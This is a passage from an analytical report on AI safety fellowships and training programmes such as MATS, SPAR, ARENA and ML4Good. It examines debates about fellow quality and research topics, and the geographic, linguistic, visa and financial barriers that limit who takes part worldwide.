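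Whether such jobs reduce risk overall depends on what the companies would do without these people. The safety staff are probably a benefit if the companies would build the same models at the same speed anyway, but the models may arrive sooner if the staff win the companies customers and lenient treatment from regulators. Nobody in the discussion had evidence on which is the case. The objection about money is easier to judge. It is fair even if the work is valuable, because a laboratory can pay for its own training. Anthropic already does, and it hires more than a third of its fellows. Donors get more for their money when fellows go on to organisations that could not have trained them.

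### The worry about a mass movement

An influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety, because rapid growth would lower the field's quality. In May 2023, MATS answered three versions of this concern.

The first was that programmes were producing more researchers than there were jobs. MATS replied that alumni had started three teams or organisations that hired others, and that it expected more employers and funders as interest in AI grew. It also counted people who went back to universities or industry as successes if they did more alignment work there or gained skills for a later job. The 2025 interviews suggest MATS was too optimistic about jobs, since employers had money but could not absorb the researchers.

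The second was that programmes would add to capabilities research. MATS said that its median participant was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject who would probably have worked in AI anyway. It advertised mainly where people concerned about AI risk would see it, and paid much less than an industry internship, partly to deter people with other motives. It also estimated that one additional safety researcher was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers worked on things of little consequence, such as image generation.

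Suppose a cohort adds 20 safety researchers and five capabilities researchers who would otherwise have done something else. By MATS's estimate, the five cancel out the work of between half and one of the 20. But people who have spent months with mentors from leading laboratories may not be typical capabilities researchers. If each of the five sped up advanced AI ten times as much as a typical capabilities researcher, they would cancel out the work of five to ten of the 20, and the cohort's net benefit to safety would be much smaller but still positive.

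One reader thought MATS should drop the worry, because by 2023 everyone knew that AI was the field to enter for money or status. Kidd agreed that MATS was not creating the hype but still wanted to select for motivation, because someone who did not care about the risk could use the programme to get into capabilities work faster, and would take a place from someone who did care.

The third worry was that fellows would defer to their mentors and stop questioning the field's assumptions. MATS required written research plans, mixed fellows from different streams in its housing, and told them to "download but don't defer". A reader raised the opposite worry, that newcomers who learn mainly from each other may repeat mistakes an experienced researcher would have corrected. Kidd replied that MATS selected people who could first absorb a mentor's views, and then gave them reasons to question those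 views.

The argument about quality resumed in 2025, after MATS had grown. Habryka said the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts and that half of the participants could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed. The acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had risen consistently. Habryka answered that acceptance rates also fall when more people learn how to impress selectors.

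Kidd's evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the average ratings in MATS's own records are flat and the coding marks are uninformative. But Habryka was also generalising from his own conversations. Someone who attended the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had fallen slightly, with fewer outstanding people but also fewer very weak ones. A few people in the eighth had apparently never thought about extinction risk, though most were very concerned about it.

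Much of the disagreement is about what makes a good fellow. Kidd accepted that mentors increasingly want people who can run experiments and care less about how well they understand strategy, and he considers this an improvement. Habryka sees it as training staff for the labs. The two are still willing to work together, since MATS lists Habryka among the names for its new founding track.

Kidd also argued that if a larger field attracts weaker people, fellowships and funders can turn them away. Commenters replied that screening takes time from skilled people, and that good candidates are easier to miss among many applicants. They also worried about local groups, where newcomers learn from each other long before any fellowship selects them. In summer 2026, mentors were interested in some MATS applicants with low scores, which supports the concern about missed candidates.

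### What fellows learn to study

More researchers would help less if they all studied the same few problems. Pranjal Garg, who had been applying to AI safety programmes with little success, looked at the projects on offer to see which research the field was prioritising. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with its research themes.

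A count of projects by topic depends on how it treats projects with more than one topic. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One of them, on detecting deception from a model's internal signals, had the tags alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so it could count once or three times. The share of projects on a topic can also differ from the share of people who study it, because a MATS stream may take several fellows and an AI Safety Camp project a whole team.

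The mix can also change quickly when a few large teams switch direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems whose solution would directly make advanced AI safer. A year later Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to be useful within about 18 months. Nanda is also a prolific MATS mentor, so his shift probably affects what many newcomers learn.

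Some critics want slower and deeper work. One MATS mentor thought a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session were fairly shallow. The mentor blamed incentives, because fellows need something to show whoever selects them next, even if the mentor would prefer them to spend three months thinking. For the next cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to spend the time that way. An applicant with no doctorate and no coding experience had looked for a stream like this and found that most mentors wanted to test a specific hypothesis.

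Some supervisors object to the methods that junior researchers want to use. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about studies with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Researchers in every discipline were more likely to value such studies than to carry them out. Technical researchers saw less advantage in them than social researchers did, and collaborated less often with other disciplines. Some junior researchers said their supervisors had discouraged them from studying people. One planned to include the work they cared about in a doctorate that would still look like ordinary AI research.

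Bo and colleagues conclude that fellowships are a good way to train junior researchers but reflect the field's "methodological insularity", and they recommend adding tracks for research with people. They did not examine any fellowship's projects, so this is their opinion rather than a finding of the survey. They all do research with people, and they recruited respondents mainly through one conference. The criticism is still plausible, because about three quarters of MATS's applicants in summer 2026 chose the empirical track, where the experiments are usually on models.

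The usual defence of letting mentors set the topics is that they can supervise only what they understand. A fellow with an original question and nobody to spot a bad experiment may waste the whole programme. Programmes still have to choose the mentors, and one critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all those who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that the critic meant two people, that experts in their field had advised on the decision, and that one of the two mentors had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow to train. The critic then praised MATS as unusually well run, but maintained that its staff could not hand responsibility for research priorities to the committee that rates prospective mentors.

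The reply justifies letting a mentor choose a fellow's topic, but it does not settle which mentors a programme should invite. Committee members drawn from today's leading organisations will tend to recognise good work when it resembles their own. MATS picks some mentors for variety, but this helps only if people with other methods apply.

Studies with people would also need more money, more time and access to an ethics board. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues had designed a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Recruiting participants and getting ethics approval are both slow, and many nonprofits have no ethics board. A fellow with a computing budget can run hundreds of experiments on a language model in a twelve-week programme, but might not get permission to interview anyone before it ends.

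## Why the programmes reach fewer people outside English-speaking countries

The main full-time fellowships with fixed offices are in Berkeley, London and Cambridge, and ARENA runs its bootcamp in London. BlueDot Impact teaches online, but it moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and BlueDot Impact says most of its staff work there or in London. Fellows can travel, so these locations do not show who attends. For that, programmes would have to publish where their participants come from, and few do:

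| Programme | What it has published about participants' origins |
|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | Graduates by country and by university |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 309 participants in 55 countries, with no breakdown |
| ARENA, 2026 | Names of countries, without numbers |
| MATS | Applicants' gender and race, but apparently not their countries |
| BlueDot Impact | Total number trained, apparently without countries |

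None of the five seems to have published participants' first languages.

The best figures are for ML Safety Scholars, where the Center for AI Safety listed a country for 62 graduates. All but 12 were in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or Ireland. Those 12 were in nine countries, including the Netherlands, India, Singapore and Indonesia. Nobody on the list was in China, Japan, Africa or Latin America. Visas and relocation cannot explain this, because the course was remote. It also paid a stipend, and *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* promised sessions at different times for people in different time zones.

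The list probably shows where students lived, not their nationality. It has 32 graduates in the United States, and 33 attended American universities, so a student from Beijing at UC Berkeley would probably count as American. The Center did not publish the countries of all applicants, so outsiders cannot tell whether people elsewhere were less likely to apply or less likely to get in. Students from outside the United States did about as well on the course as the Americans, with no significant difference in grades or dropout, though with about 100 students the Center could have detected only a large one.

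SPAR had 309 participants in 55 countries. This may be much wider coverage, but as many as 255 of them could have been in one country, with one in each of the other 54. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, gives no further detail. That same autumn, Kairos supported the organisers of university AI safety groups in only 11 countries, so participants in at least 44 of SPAR's 55 countries had no student group with that support.

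ARENA's two runs in the first half of 2026 included people from Argentina, India, Russia and Turkey. The unsigned analysis of MATS's records covers gender and race in *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and education in *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, but neither breaks applicants down by country. Race is a poor substitute for country, because an applicant from Seoul and one who grew up in Los Angeles with Korean parents may tick the same box.

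Even complete figures would need a baseline. The countries where machine-learning researchers took their first degrees would be a better one than world population, because few people anywhere are ready to do machine-learning research. China trains a very large share of these researchers, and many later move to the United States, so it is striking that no ML Safety Scholars graduate lived in China. For Africa, most of the gap appears long before anyone applies to a fellowship. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, reports that African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences, although the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people. A fellowship that selected only on conference papers would admit almost nobody from Africa, even if it treated every applicant alike.

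### English in applications and research

Researchers publish most work on language models in English, and the programmes teach in English too. ML4Good taught all its summer 2026 camps in English, including those in France. Anyone who joins a mentor's project has to read papers and discuss results, so programmes have good reason to require some English.

Applicants to MATS may write thousands of words, and the programme's ban on using language models may stop them from having a model translate or correct their English.

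An editor who worked in Russian-language media for fifteen years before moving to the United States described this problem in 2026, after trying to enter AI safety. The editor translated the account with Claude's help, then checked all the arguments. A MATS applicant who wrote an essay this way might break the rules.

According to the editor, readers can mistake unfamiliar phrasing for imprecise thinking. AI safety forums also favour writers who spell out their assumptions and say how sure they are of each claim. Someone who learned to show authority by bringing a subject together, with few hedges, may seem to reason worse when they only write differently. This is one person's experience rather than a survey. Stating uncertainty is useful in research, so selectors have reason to look for it. But a good researcher can learn to write that way in a few weeks, and an applicant whom MATS has already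 rejected does not get the chance.

MATS could test whether its selection has this problem by rewriting a hundred old applications in two versions with the same content, one in fluent English and one in the English of a competent second-language writer, and comparing the grades its language models give them. It does not appear to have published such a test.

Where participants come from probably depends more on contact with the communities where the programmes advertise than on language. Many students in the Netherlands and Denmark read and write English very well, but together these countries had only three of the 62 ML Safety Scholars graduates on the list. Universities in India and Nigeria teach in English, but India had only two graduates on the list and Nigeria had none.

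### Visas and relocation

Visa rules depend on nationality rather than language, so an Indian who has studied in English since childhood can find it harder to attend a programme abroad than a German with modest English. For its research phase in Berkeley in early 2024, MATS told people from countries in the American Visa Waiver Program that they could apply online, which took three days. Everyone else from abroad had to apply for a B-1 visitor visa. The waiver programme covered most of western Europe, Japan and Australia, but not India, China or any African country.

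MATS now arranges J-1 exchange visas for Berkeley, which removes some of the paperwork, but a consulate can still refuse the visa. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Hosting STEM Exchange Visitors*, an approved sponsor issues the documents, and the visitor then uses them to apply. MATS suggests a London place without visa support as an alternative, but this is most useful to people who already have the right to be in Britain. The MATS Residency accepts applicants from any country and provides visa support to those who relocate, but it has at most 30 places a year.

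Timing can also be a problem. ARENA told applicants its final decisions about six weeks before its summer 2026 bootcamp began, and gave the same notice for the winter run. That may be too short for someone who has to wait for a visa appointment. Across the two runs, 17 of the 69 people ARENA selected could not attend. ARENA attributes this only to "personal circumstances", which could mean a visa problem, a job or a sick parent. It doesn't separate the reasons or give them by country, so we can't tell how many people missed the bootcamp because of visas. In the winter run, ARENA also admitted four people who had done well in earlier rounds but had been unable to attend.

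Remote participation would avoid the visa problem, but the most selective fellowships discourage it. MATS prefers fellows to come in person and considers remote participation only for exceptional candidates, case by case, so applicants who cannot travel have to be stronger than those who can. In winter 2023–24, five of its 63 fellows were fully remote, according to Rocket and colleagues. MATS is more flexible about the extension, and fellows who have spent 10 or 12 weeks in Berkeley can continue from home with pay.

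### Money and career risk

MATS pays its fellows and covers their housing and travel, so money is mostly a problem for people who are still trying to get in. The usual steps before it, such as SPAR, are unpaid. Someone who does two 13-week SPAR projects at 15 hours a week works 390 hours without pay, or almost ten full working weeks, not counting the time spent applying to fellowships.

The editor points out that people in mid-career often have rent, children or parents to support. They have to study and build a portfolio around a paid job, which cuts into their sleep, health and family life. A route that is formally open to everyone therefore selects people who can afford months of unpaid work, and they are not always those with the most to contribute.

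This difficulty is not specific to any country, since a software engineer with three children in Ohio has it too. Lower incomes make it worse in poorer countries. A $1,000 trip to a conference costs two days' pay for someone who earns $10,000 a month and a month's pay for someone who earns $1,000.

Differences in living costs can also work in a newcomer's favour. The stipend from ML Safety Scholars would have lasted a student in Jakarta much longer than one in San Francisco, so the same money pays for more study time there. The Center's next course lost this advantage because it limited its stipend to people who could legally work in the United States. BlueDot Impact now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field. The smallest of these could support someone for a few months in London, or for more than a year in many other cities.

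People who have to move also risk more if the fellowship doesn't lead to a job. After a fellowship in London, a Londoner can apply to other organisations in the city, but a fellow from abroad may have to leave when the visa ends. That fellow may have given up a job at home to attend, and may return to a country with no AI safety employers.

The editor proposes that organisations pay newcomers for small, well-defined tasks, such as building an evaluation or translating an important text. The editor answers the objection that money for unproven people is scarce by saying that the organisation pays for finished work, which also shows what the person can do. This answer is sensible, but the proposal does less to address the shortage of experienced staff, since one of them has to define each task and check the result.

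### Contacts and familiar credentials

ARENA advertises mainly in AI safety channels such as Slack groups, on its own mailing list, and on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism. These reach people already interested in safety, as ARENA intends, but a strong programmer in São Paulo or Hanoi who follows none of them may never hear of ARENA. ARENA could advertise more widely and screen for motivation later, but it would then have to read more applications.

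Contacts may still matter after people apply, since MATS mentors more often ranked applicants who had a referee at a safety organisation. People usually get such a referee by working with someone in the field, and remote training does not always provide one. ML Safety Scholars told applicants that it would not write reference letters, because the lectures were public recordings and none of its teaching assistants was a professor. Its students could therefore finish ten weeks of nearly full-time work without gaining a referee for their next application.

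The editor considers the lack of opportunities to meet researchers the hardest barrier, because people cannot remove it by their own efforts. Many of the main events take place in the United States or Britain, and a livestream gives remote viewers the talks without the conversations in the corridor. People with an unfamiliar degree, by contrast, can help their case by publishing work that others can inspect, such as a small test of a model's behaviour with its data and failures explained. The editor has done this by publishing several evaluation tools.

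Similarly, ARENA's participants repeatedly told the programme in summer 2026 that they had learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. Six were in a hiring process when the bootcamp ended, and for two of them the process had started directly because they were in the building.

Some programmes try to make credentials matter less. MATS says it judges applicants for its residency on the quality of their work and does not require a doctorate or a long list of publications. This should help people from universities that selectors in Berkeley do not know. However, an expert has to read each applicant's work, which is feasible for a programme with 30 places. MATS could hardly do this for all of the more than 2,000 people who apply to a summer fellowship.

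### How small differences multiply

These barriers affect different stages on the way to a fellowship, so their effects multiply. Suppose there are 10,000 people near the existing programmes who could do the research, and 10,000 equally able people elsewhere. The percentages are invented:

| Stage | Near the programmes | People left | Elsewhere | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | – | 10,000 | – | 10,000 |
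| Hear of the programme | 20% | 2,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Apply | 20% | 400 | 10% | 50 |
| Are admitted | 5% | 20 | 4% | 2 |
| Can attend | 95% | 19 | 70% | 1.4 |

People nearby have almost 14 times as many fellows as people elsewhere, although the two groups differ by no more than a factor of four at any single stage. Hearing of the programme matters most. If people elsewhere heard of it as often as people nearby, and nothing else changed, they would have 5.6 fellows instead of 1.4. Making them equally likely to apply would give 2.8, solving the attendance problem would give 1.9, and admitting them at the same rate would give 1.75.

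The programme itself would see very little of this, because the two largest differences occur among people who never apply. If it compared acceptance rates, it would find 5% for one group and 4% for the other, and might reasonably conclude that its selection was nearly fair. This is a good reason for programmes to publish the number of applicants from each country as well as the number admitted.

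In practice, the effects of these barriers may not simply multiply. If a programme advertised in many new places, the additional people it reached might be less interested than those who had found it themselves, and a smaller share of them would apply. The same people may also face several barriers at once. Suppose 30 of 100 admitted applicants cannot get a visa, and the same 30 cannot afford to leave their jobs. Neither visa support nor a higher stipend would then bring in any of them on its own. The editor describes mid-career applicants from other countries in similar terms, and argues that this is why schemes that remove only one obstacle often miss them.

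### Whether the world has fewer alignment researchers as a result

Recruiting more widely would not increase the number of fellows in a programme with a fixed number of places. In the example, if all the percentages for people elsewhere rose to match those for people in English-speaking countries, they would have 19 fellows instead of 1.4, but the programme would have to turn away about 18 people it now admits. The field would gain only to the extent that the newcomers were better than those they replaced. If jobs and supervisors limit the field, as the employers interviewed by MATS suggested, wider recruitment by existing programmes will not add many researchers.

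Free course material and migration also reduce the loss. A student in Lagos can use the free material from BlueDot and ARENA as easily as one in London, though it does not come with a mentor. Migration probably helps more. Many of the strongest students from China, India and eastern Europe go abroad for a doctorate or a job, and can then apply to MATS from Boston or Zurich. This does not help someone who would make a good researcher but has to stay at home, perhaps to look after relatives.

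People can also become alignment researchers without any of these programmes. China is the most important case, because it has large universities and companies that build advanced models. In February 2022 an analyst at Concordia, which promotes safe AI with a focus on China, described growing interest there. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advised the government on AI strategy, had written with colleagues about the risks of AGI. They summarised possible approaches to alignment, drawing on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and acknowledged that China had paid the subject relatively little attention. Concordia had also organised what it called the first lecture series on alignment in China, whose speakers included Paul Christiano, and translated alignment texts for it.

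Chinese universities have since taken up alignment research. Peking University, for example, has an alignment research group whose members led a long English-language survey of the field. Doctoral students in such a group have a supervisor and several years to work, which is more than any fellowship offers, and they don't need an American visa. Counts of fellows leave these students out and so understate China's contribution.

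The analyst thought in 2022 that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability and neglected questions closer to alignment, such as how to specify a system's goals. If so, Chinese universities were not a full substitute for MATS at the time. But the two differed less than this suggests, because 52% of the presentations by MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 featured interpretability research. Another participant in the 2022 discussion said that Mandarin speakers who wanted to work on alignment would find few courses, if any, that taught the necessary skills, and thought the AGI Safety Fundamentals readings should be translated before general career advice.

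There is some evidence of unmet demand, which strengthens the case that there is a loss. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos decided to concentrate on programmes that cost little per extra participant, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people in the latest round. When remote places were available, people in dozens of countries took them. By one estimate, SPAR has rejected about four in five applicants. If many of them live in countries without a programme, their demand is going unmet. Kairos could show whether this is so by publishing the countries of the applicants it rejected.

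### Research topics that get less attention

The loss may be easier to see in what researchers study. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked for papers with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They found nearly 300 from 2020 to 2024, removed the 28% that were not about the safety of language models, and recorded by hand which languages the others studied:

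| Year | English only | Another language, or several | Share in English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Mandarin, the second most common language, appeared in about a tenth as many papers as English. Smaller languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

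Yong and colleagues emphasise that the gap is growing, and in absolute terms it grew from five papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the share of papers on English alone hardly changed after 2020, apart from swings in years with very few papers, so research on other languages has grown about as fast. The gap could be wider at the large machine-learning conferences, where much alignment research appears, because Yong and colleagues chose conferences where they expected more variety of languages.

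The count covers the languages the papers study, regardless of who wrote them. A team in Beijing that tests a model on English questions adds to the English total, and the sample does not include papers in Chinese-language journals. Researchers everywhere have reasons to work in English, since most standard tests are in English, as are the papers they want to compare their results with. The review is therefore good evidence that some topics are neglected, but it gives almost no evidence of whether people from particular countries are missing from the field.

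Neglecting languages other than English can hide safety failures. Yong and colleagues reproduce harmlessness scores, out of 100, for several models in ten languages. ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English and 62.6 in Bengali, while Vicuna, an open model, scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores do not describe current ones, but they show how a developer who tested only in English could have mistaken an unsafe model for a safe one. The failure resembles the coin example of goal misgeneralisation.

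Companies had done little to check for this. Of the 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a report, 20 supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in several languages.

Some alignment work needs local knowledge. In South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult for someone of Asian descent who has adopted Western values, and a filter built from American examples would probably let it through. A Malaysian researcher in Berkeley would know the insult as well as one in Kuala Lumpur, so recruiting from more countries could help even if the programmes stayed where they are. But a study of how people in Malaysia use and misuse a model would be much easier to carry out in Malaysia.

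Okolo objects more broadly that discussions of AI safety give too much weight to speculative risks to human survival and too little to harm that people already suffer, and that this reflects the priorities of rich countries. Many people in the field would reply that a catastrophe would affect poor countries too. This disagreement may affect who gets into the programmes. If the reference ranking of AI risks that MATS uses to score applicants puts catastrophic risks first, people who share Okolo's view will lose points wherever they live. MATS was set up to reduce catastrophic risk, so it has a reason to use such a ranking. But if it recruited more widely and kept the same mentors and ranking, it would probably get fellows from more countries without getting much more research on existing harms.

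## Training programmes in Latin America, Africa, Asia and continental Europe

Organisers have tried several ways of reaching people far from Berkeley and London. ML4Good runs a short bootcamp in different countries. Impact Academy planned to place people with AI safety organisations abroad, and the organisers of the LATAM Research Fellowship wanted to mentor Latin Americans online. AI Safety South Africa ran a fellowship in Cape Town, and AI Safety Nepal has been raising money for a local course. Only ML4Good and the Cape Town fellowship appear to have reported on people who finished the programme.

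### ML4Good's travelling bootcamp

EffiSciences, a French nonprofit with ties to effective altruism, started ML4Good in 2022 with a free bootcamp for French speakers. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, describes ten days in a rented country lodge with two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. For much of the camp, trainees spent about seven hours a day on MLAB-style exercises and heard talks about AI safety in the evenings.

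Dana and colleagues counted 16 of the 36 people who attended the two French camps as highly involved in AI safety afterwards. The term covered people who were studying further, writing blog posts or running courses, as well as researchers. Dana and colleagues estimated that the share of this work that would not have happened without the camps was equivalent to 7.4 full-time people. At about €900 per participant, the camps cost roughly €4,400 per additional full-time equivalent. BlueDot's comparable figure of about £7,500 came from a follow-up more than a year later, whereas Dana and colleagues were estimating what their participants would do in the coming months.

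The organisers kept the camp short because they thought that it helped mainly by getting people started and that participants could learn more machine learning afterwards. They soon switched to English so that people from other countries could apply, and the quality of those applicants impressed them.

Carolina Oliveira, who then worked at ML4Good, described the later selection process in an interview with Gergő Gáspár of AI Safety Hungary. Each camp received 130 to 150 applications. Staff read them all without using AI, interviewed about 40 people and chose about 20, or roughly one applicant in seven. ML4Good added the interviews, which last about 15 minutes, because applicants could use a language model to write convincingly about their motivation. Interviewers cared more about people's plans than about their technical background.

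An ML4Good camp cost €30,000 on average, or about €1,500 per participant. The cheapest cost €22,000 for 20 people and the most expensive about €40,000 for 26. Staff were the largest expense, followed by the venue, which costs much less in Brazil or Colombia than in Britain. ML4Good planned 12 camps that year with only two full-time employees, and hired teachers for each camp.

Open Philanthropy has paid for much of this. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* lists a grant of $140,382. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, reports a later grant of £709,496 over two years, which would cover roughly 27 camps at the average price, or about one a month.

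ML4Good has also held camps in Switzerland, Germany and Singapore. The Singapore camp in September 2025 had 14 participants from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, China and Japan, according to *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*. In spring 2026, ML4Good offered camps in Europe, Canada and South Africa. For the autumn, ML4Good (2026) announced two governance and strategy camps in France and two technical camps, one in France and one in Britain. It also expected to add a camp in East Asia.

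ML4Good expects applicants to choose the camp in their own part of the world. Its *Autumn '26 Re-application* form explains that this reduces travel and builds regional communities. It also keeps fares down for participants, who pay for their own travel. When Oliveira gave the interview, they could get at most €180 towards the fare.

ML4Good has found it harder to reach people outside the existing community than to move the camp. Oliveira called marketing "a huge pain point", because ML4Good did not know where to look for motivated people who had never heard of the field. According to *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*, one participant in a governance camp in Lyon, an Indian project manager living in Germany, found it on the 80,000 Hours job board. The participant had already read about AI safety, and had read a book from 80,000 Hours.

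### Impact Academy's placements abroad

Impact Academy planned to move people to places where experienced researchers already worked. Its founders set it up in February 2023, after running a six-month course for students and young professionals. According to its *Brief Theory of Change and Plans*, the founders had received more than $3 million to establish the organisation and run its next projects.

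In late 2024 Impact Academy invited applications for a Global AI Safety Fellowship. *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* promised full-time, in-person placements of three to six months. The partners included the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the British government's AI safety institute. Gáspár (2024), in *Global AIS Fellowship (paid opportunity, deadline is 31st Dec)*, relayed a call for up to ten fellows, with pay of up to $5,000 a month depending on the region. Ten fellows at the maximum rate for six months would have cost $300,000 before travel and research expenses.

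The ideal applicant had at least a year of professional programming experience, a strong background in machine learning and some outstanding achievement, but did not need to have worked on AI safety. Impact Academy offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, and recruited advisers to search for talent in their own regions. Its *Talent Identification Advisor* suggested looking among people involved in science olympiads and staff at large technology companies and trading firms. Advisers could reach people who would never see a notice on an AI safety forum. But people with olympiad medals or jobs at trading firms already have good prospects, and this method would probably miss able people from less well-known universities.

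Impact Academy said that fellows whose visas were late could start work in shared offices at AI safety hubs. This would not help fellows who were refused visas, and a fellow whose nearest hub was in another country might need a visa to go there too.

Impact Academy does not appear to have published how many people it placed or what they did next, and it is unclear whether the fellowship ran in 2026. Axiom Futures, an Indian organisation that Impact Academy incubated, had already launched a two-month fellowship in Bangalore in June 2024. It offered mentors from AI safety organisations, a stipend, housing and a funded week in London, where fellows could meet researchers without having to move abroad.

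### Online mentoring for Latin America

The organisers of the LATAM Research Fellowship proposed 12 weeks of mentoring for Latin American students and professionals. Each mentor would design a project, choose a team and meet with them for an hour a week. The organisers were looking for five mentors in governance and two in alignment, and planned to give less weight to conventional credentials than existing fellowships do. They described the fellowship as an early-stage idea and named no funder, budget or number of fellows. They do not appear to have reported a cohort since.

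The mentoring would have been mainly in English, and mentors did not need Spanish or Portuguese, so the organisers could have recruited them from anywhere. But fellows would have needed nearly as much English as participants in SPAR, which Latin Americans could already join from home. The fellowship would have added contact with others from the region and a selection process in which they did not compete with applicants from Stanford.

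Seven mentors meeting their teams once a week would have spent a total of 84 hours in meetings over the programme. Remote mentoring therefore takes little of mentors' time, but a team of four would have shared just 12 hours of its mentor's time.

AI Safety México attracted beginners to a shorter event, a weekend hackathon with sites in Mérida and Guadalajara. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 attended, and they submitted 19 projects. Almost none of them had any experience of AI safety. According to *Running Two AI Safety Hackathon Hubs in Mexico*, one project ranked in the top fifth of all entries to a hackathon across the Global South, and four in the top half. The organisers were pleased with this result, though a typical set of 19 entries would have had about four in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. A below-average result is unsurprising for beginners. One team went on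 to a fellowship at Apart Research, which gave it support beyond the weekend.

### A fellowship in Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa ran the three-month Cooperative AI Research Fellowship from January to April 2026 with the University of Cape Town and two foreign organisations, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Principles of Intelligence. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and how they can help people cooperate.

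Before applications closed in October 2025, Leo Hyams, the director of AI Safety South Africa, appealed for donations on Manifund, a website where projects seek funding. Hyams put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow. The Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000 and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had given $30,000, which together would pay for six fellows. The programme had room for up to nine more, and Hyams thought 12 to 15 fellows would be ideal because they learn from each other.

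Ten fellows took part, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. That was more than the organisers could afford when they launched the appeal, but fewer than the 12 advertised in the University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety work, also contributed, and the cloud company Lambda provided computing.

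Stipends made up 46% of the planned budget, accommodation 10%, research managers 9% and computing 2%. The computing budget came to about $410 per fellow, which explains why the donation from Lambda mattered. MATS budgeted $12,000 per fellow for computing in summer 2026. Cape Town was cheaper, but part of the difference comes from lower stipends and donated computing rather than from the location. A newer three-month fellowship in Singapore offers up to $30,000 in computing per project, more than the total cost per fellow in Cape Town.

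More than 1,000 people applied, and about one in 100 got in, a lower share than at MATS. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. If each fellow is counted under one country, at most four were from African countries, because at least one came from each of the other six. The listing *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* had promised that at least 30% would be from South Africa. On the same count, the programme met this target only if exactly three fellows were from South Africa and one was from each of the other seven countries.

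The programme planned for a mixed group because Hyams wanted to offer an alternative to people who face restrictive visa rules in Britain and the United States. Fellows from abroad needed a South African visitor visa, which the programme did not sponsor, although it helped with extensions. The fellowship gave people from Sudan, India and China a place to do research together, but it did much less to improve access for Africans, since it took at most four.

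Most of the supervisors worked elsewhere, at institutions such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. AI Safety South Africa supplied research managers, including Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town. The organisers could therefore start without senior researchers in the city, as long as supervisors elsewhere were willing to help.

Fellows produced research posters, and some presented their work to more than 80 guests. Two fellows built Habermolt, a tool for studying whether AI agents can find out people's views and represent them faithfully when deliberating with other agents. Another designed a benchmark that tests whether agents can identify when they are allowed to share private information. Hyams called the fellowship "a great success", but it is too early to judge it by the fellows' careers. Neither Hyams nor the Cooperative AI Foundation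 mentioned a second round when reporting on the first.

### A course in Nepal

AI Safety Nepal held its first event in Kathmandu in May 2026. More than 70 people applied within a week, and the organisers chose 50. Over 85% of those chosen said they would be interested in something longer. The organisers then sought funding on Manifund for a five-week, in-person course, which they called the country's first dedicated AI safety fellowship. Participants would meet in groups of five, and the organisers would support three to five of the best projects for another three months.

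The course would cost $5,527 and the later mentoring $5,500, together a little over half of what one fellow cost in Cape Town. The appeal was still $8,118 short, so if its goal was the full amount, it had raised about $2,900, enough for half of the course. None of this shows that the course took place. Expressing interest is also easier than attending every week, and in Mexico nearly two fifths of those who registered for a single weekend did not attend.

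The organisers can keep costs low partly because they plan to use an existing textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas* from the French centre CeSIA, instead of writing a curriculum. A local group therefore mainly needs a room, facilitators and somebody to organise the meetings. CeSIA says ML4Good also uses its material, and that AI Safety India planned to use it for a course in 2025. The expected workload for that course was six to ten hours a week, according to *Fundamentals of Safe AI Phase 1*.

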